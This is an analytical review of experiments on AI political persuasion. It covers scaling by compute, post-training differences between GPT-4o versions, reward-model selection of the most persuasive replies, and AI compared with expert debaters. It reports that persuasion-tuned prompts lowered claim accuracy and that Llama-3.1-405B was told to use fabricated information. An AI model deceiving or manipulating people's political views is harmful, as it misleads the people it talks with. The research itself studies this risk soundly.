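*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in Science in December 2025, reports three experiments with UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 models that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so there were 42,357 different individuals.

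The researchers measured scale by effective compute, the amount of calculation used to pre-train a model. Their figures for open-weight models come to six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so doubling either the parameter count or the amount of text doubles the compute. For closed models, they used outside estimates.

Across the 17 models compared on scale, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Developers had post-trained some of these models themselves, which could distort the comparison. The researchers had tuned the rest on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, and among these the gain was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among the developer-tuned models, the gain was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), an interval that includes both no gain and a gain as large as the one in the full set.

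### Is the curve bending?

To test for curvature, the researchers fitted both a straight line and a flexible curve against the logarithm of compute, then compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. For the full set of models, the two predicted about equally well. For the uniformly tuned models, the flexible curve did better, but by slightly less than two standard errors, so the researchers kept the straight line.

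The estimates for the ten uniformly tuned models in the first experiment give an idea of which way the curve might bend:

| Model | Compute (smallest model = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.2 points |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 4 | 1.7 points |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8 | 3.1 points |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 23 | 5.4 points |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 47 | 4.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 5.2 points |
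| Qwen1.5-32B | 107 | 7.4 points |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 180 | 6.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 875 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5,063 | 8.7 points |

A straight line through the first five models rises by about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a line through the upper five still rises, but by only about 1.6. Shrinking returns per doubling would produce this pattern, as in the upper part of the S-shaped curve that fitted the static messages best. But each slope is estimated from only five models, and a difference between model families could also produce the pattern, since the first five are all Qwen models and the two largest are Llama models.

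### Comparing the slopes for messages and conversations

The static-message study found a gain of about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This isn't directly comparable with the conversation slope of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, compute grows tenfold, and the conversation slope predicts a gain of 1.6 points. If the training text also grows tenfold, compute grows a hundredfold and the predicted gain is 3.2 points. The range of models also affects the comparison, because the static-message study included models as small as 70 million parameters, where a small increase in size can turn garbled text into readable text.

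Plotting the conversation results against parameter count instead removes most of the gap. For the uniformly tuned models, the slope is roughly 2.3 to 2.8 points per tenfold increase, depending on how much weight the more precise estimates receive and whether the second experiment is included. These slopes give little support to Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that conversation could benefit more from scale than static messages do, although the two studies used different countries, issues and tuning data.

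The two papers therefore describe similar results, but one emphasizes diminishing returns and the other a reliable gain from scale. Both descriptions are correct for a log-linear curve. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, emphasizes the reliable gain.

### Post-training at equal scale

The conversation study's most important result for the forecast is a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025. By outside estimates, both used the same compute, but the later version was 3.50 points more persuasive. Excluding conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training, the gap was 3.15 points, about what the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers attribute the gap to post-training, though only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed.

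The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than two models that were probably much larger. It moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. GPT-4.5 used an estimated five to six times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 used about twelve times as much.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Their more successful method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for the open-weight models. It raised Llama-3.1-8B from 5.9 to 9.0 points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had about 50 times the compute. The gain for developer-tuned models was only 0.63 points. Training models to imitate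 successful conversations had no significant effect.

These results make the top of the static-message curve harder to interpret, because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus kept their developers' post-training. If these two models have 300 billion parameters, the log-linear curve predicts a gain of about 1.8 points over the largest open-weight model. A 3.5-point shift from post-training could create or hide that entire gain.

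The distortion could run in either direction. The improvement in GPT-4o suggests that a frontier model's original post-training can leave it much less persuasive than it could be, which would exaggerate the flattening. But the conversation study also tested two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, and the one tuned by its developer, Alibaba, was 2.4 points more persuasive than the one tuned by the researchers. A similar advantage for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus would have hidden some of the flattening.

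Giving models personal information, such as a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, mattered much less, adding 0.43 points on average. The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personalization. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points. This is above the estimated ceiling of about 12 points for static messages, but it does not contradict that estimate, which excluded conversations and persuasion training.

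### Static messages from newer models

Two of the three experiments also included a group that read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. This part of the study is closest to the original forecast.

| Model | Effect of a static message | Extra effect of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6.1 points | 2.94 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 3.60 points |

The paper gives the extra effect as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

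GPT-4.5's static messages were 0.8 points more persuasive than GPT-4o's, with an estimated five to six times the compute. This small gain is consistent with the forecast, but it is equally consistent with the gain of about 1.2 points that the slope from the conversations would predict. The margin of error on the difference is roughly ±1.5 points, and the messages came from separate experiments, one covering ten issues and the other several hundred. Both models' effects are also close to the 6.2 points that Hackenburg and Margetts measured for generic GPT-4 messages in the United States, so there is no sign of a large jump.

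The advantage of conversation over a static message may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first experiment again a month later and found a remaining effect of 3.2 points for a conversation with GPT-4o and 3.0 points for its static message.

Another research group, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), found no clear advantage for conversation even at the start. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two US experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move participants away from their existing view with a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a six-turn conversation making direct arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew on the participant's own beliefs and experiences. Most of these approaches shifted opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The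 direct conversation did about as well as the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest.

Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could have detected differences above about 1.5 points, so they should have detected a 3-point advantage for conversation. The number of turns does not explain the disagreement, since conversations in the UK study averaged seven. The difference in models might explain it, because GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The content of the conversations might also explain it. Argyle's group wanted to isolate the effect of interaction and checked that the core arguments were similar in every condition. If conversation persuades mainly by giving people more information, keeping the arguments similar could remove much of its advantage.

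### Information density as a rival explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI conversations persuade through the information they contain. They measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Information density could also explain why larger models might persuade better, and it has different implications for the forecast than task completion does. A model with a perfect task completion score can still add claims as long as it has room. A 200-word message has little room, so an advantage in information density might show up in conversation and be almost invisible in static messages.

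The main evidence comes from randomly assigned prompts. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on storytelling or moral values did no better than the simple instruction, or did worse. Across all eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points.

With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But inaccuracy did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

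The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. With the reward model, the open-weight models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. In one set of conversations, a prompt modelled on parliamentary debate produced fewer claims than the information prompt (5.7 against 8.9) but had a slightly larger effect. A prompt also changes more than the number of claims, so this analysis has the same weakness as the one for task completion. Because the experiment randomly assigned prompts, it cannot show that larger models are more persuasive because they supply more facts.

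### Experiments with models from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tested newer models, but mainly to compare AI with human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, on 19,145 people in two experiments in August and November 2025. The models talked with participants about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. The main outcome was the share of people who supported the model's position, so the results can't be compared with average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale.

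On immigration, conversations with AI raised this share by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, conversations raised it by 13.6 points. A technical fault had left the minimum wage video blank, so its figure of 5.9 points is an estimate from an earlier experiment. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness. They base this partly on their own earlier study, in which an older Claude model did no better than campaign advertisements. But the new experiments did not compare old and new models side by side, or models of different sizes. They also included no static message written by AI, so the comparison with videos combines the effect of conversation with any difference in quality between AI and human arguments.

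Their results also complicate the claim that denser information makes models more persuasive. The information prompt from the UK study did not increase persuasion overall. It appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the model urged people to take action were more persuasive, but models may do this more often once someone agrees.

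In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found stronger support for the role of information. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations, they compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people. AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. After 43 of the debaters received further coaching, AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

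The researchers then made the AI write at human speed and length. It had averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Much of its advantage seems to depend on how much text it can deliver, which would also limit what a better model could gain in a 200-word message. But the limits also left less room for examples, explanations and replies to objections, so the result does not show that the number of facts in particular made the difference.

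None of the four research questions in this study concerns model size or static messages. Its estimates imply that AI moved opinion by about 13 to 14 points in the experiments with debaters, compared with 12.7 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o with a reward model. The comparison is loose because the issues and control groups differed, but it shows no sign of a dramatic rise in persuasiveness, even in conversation.
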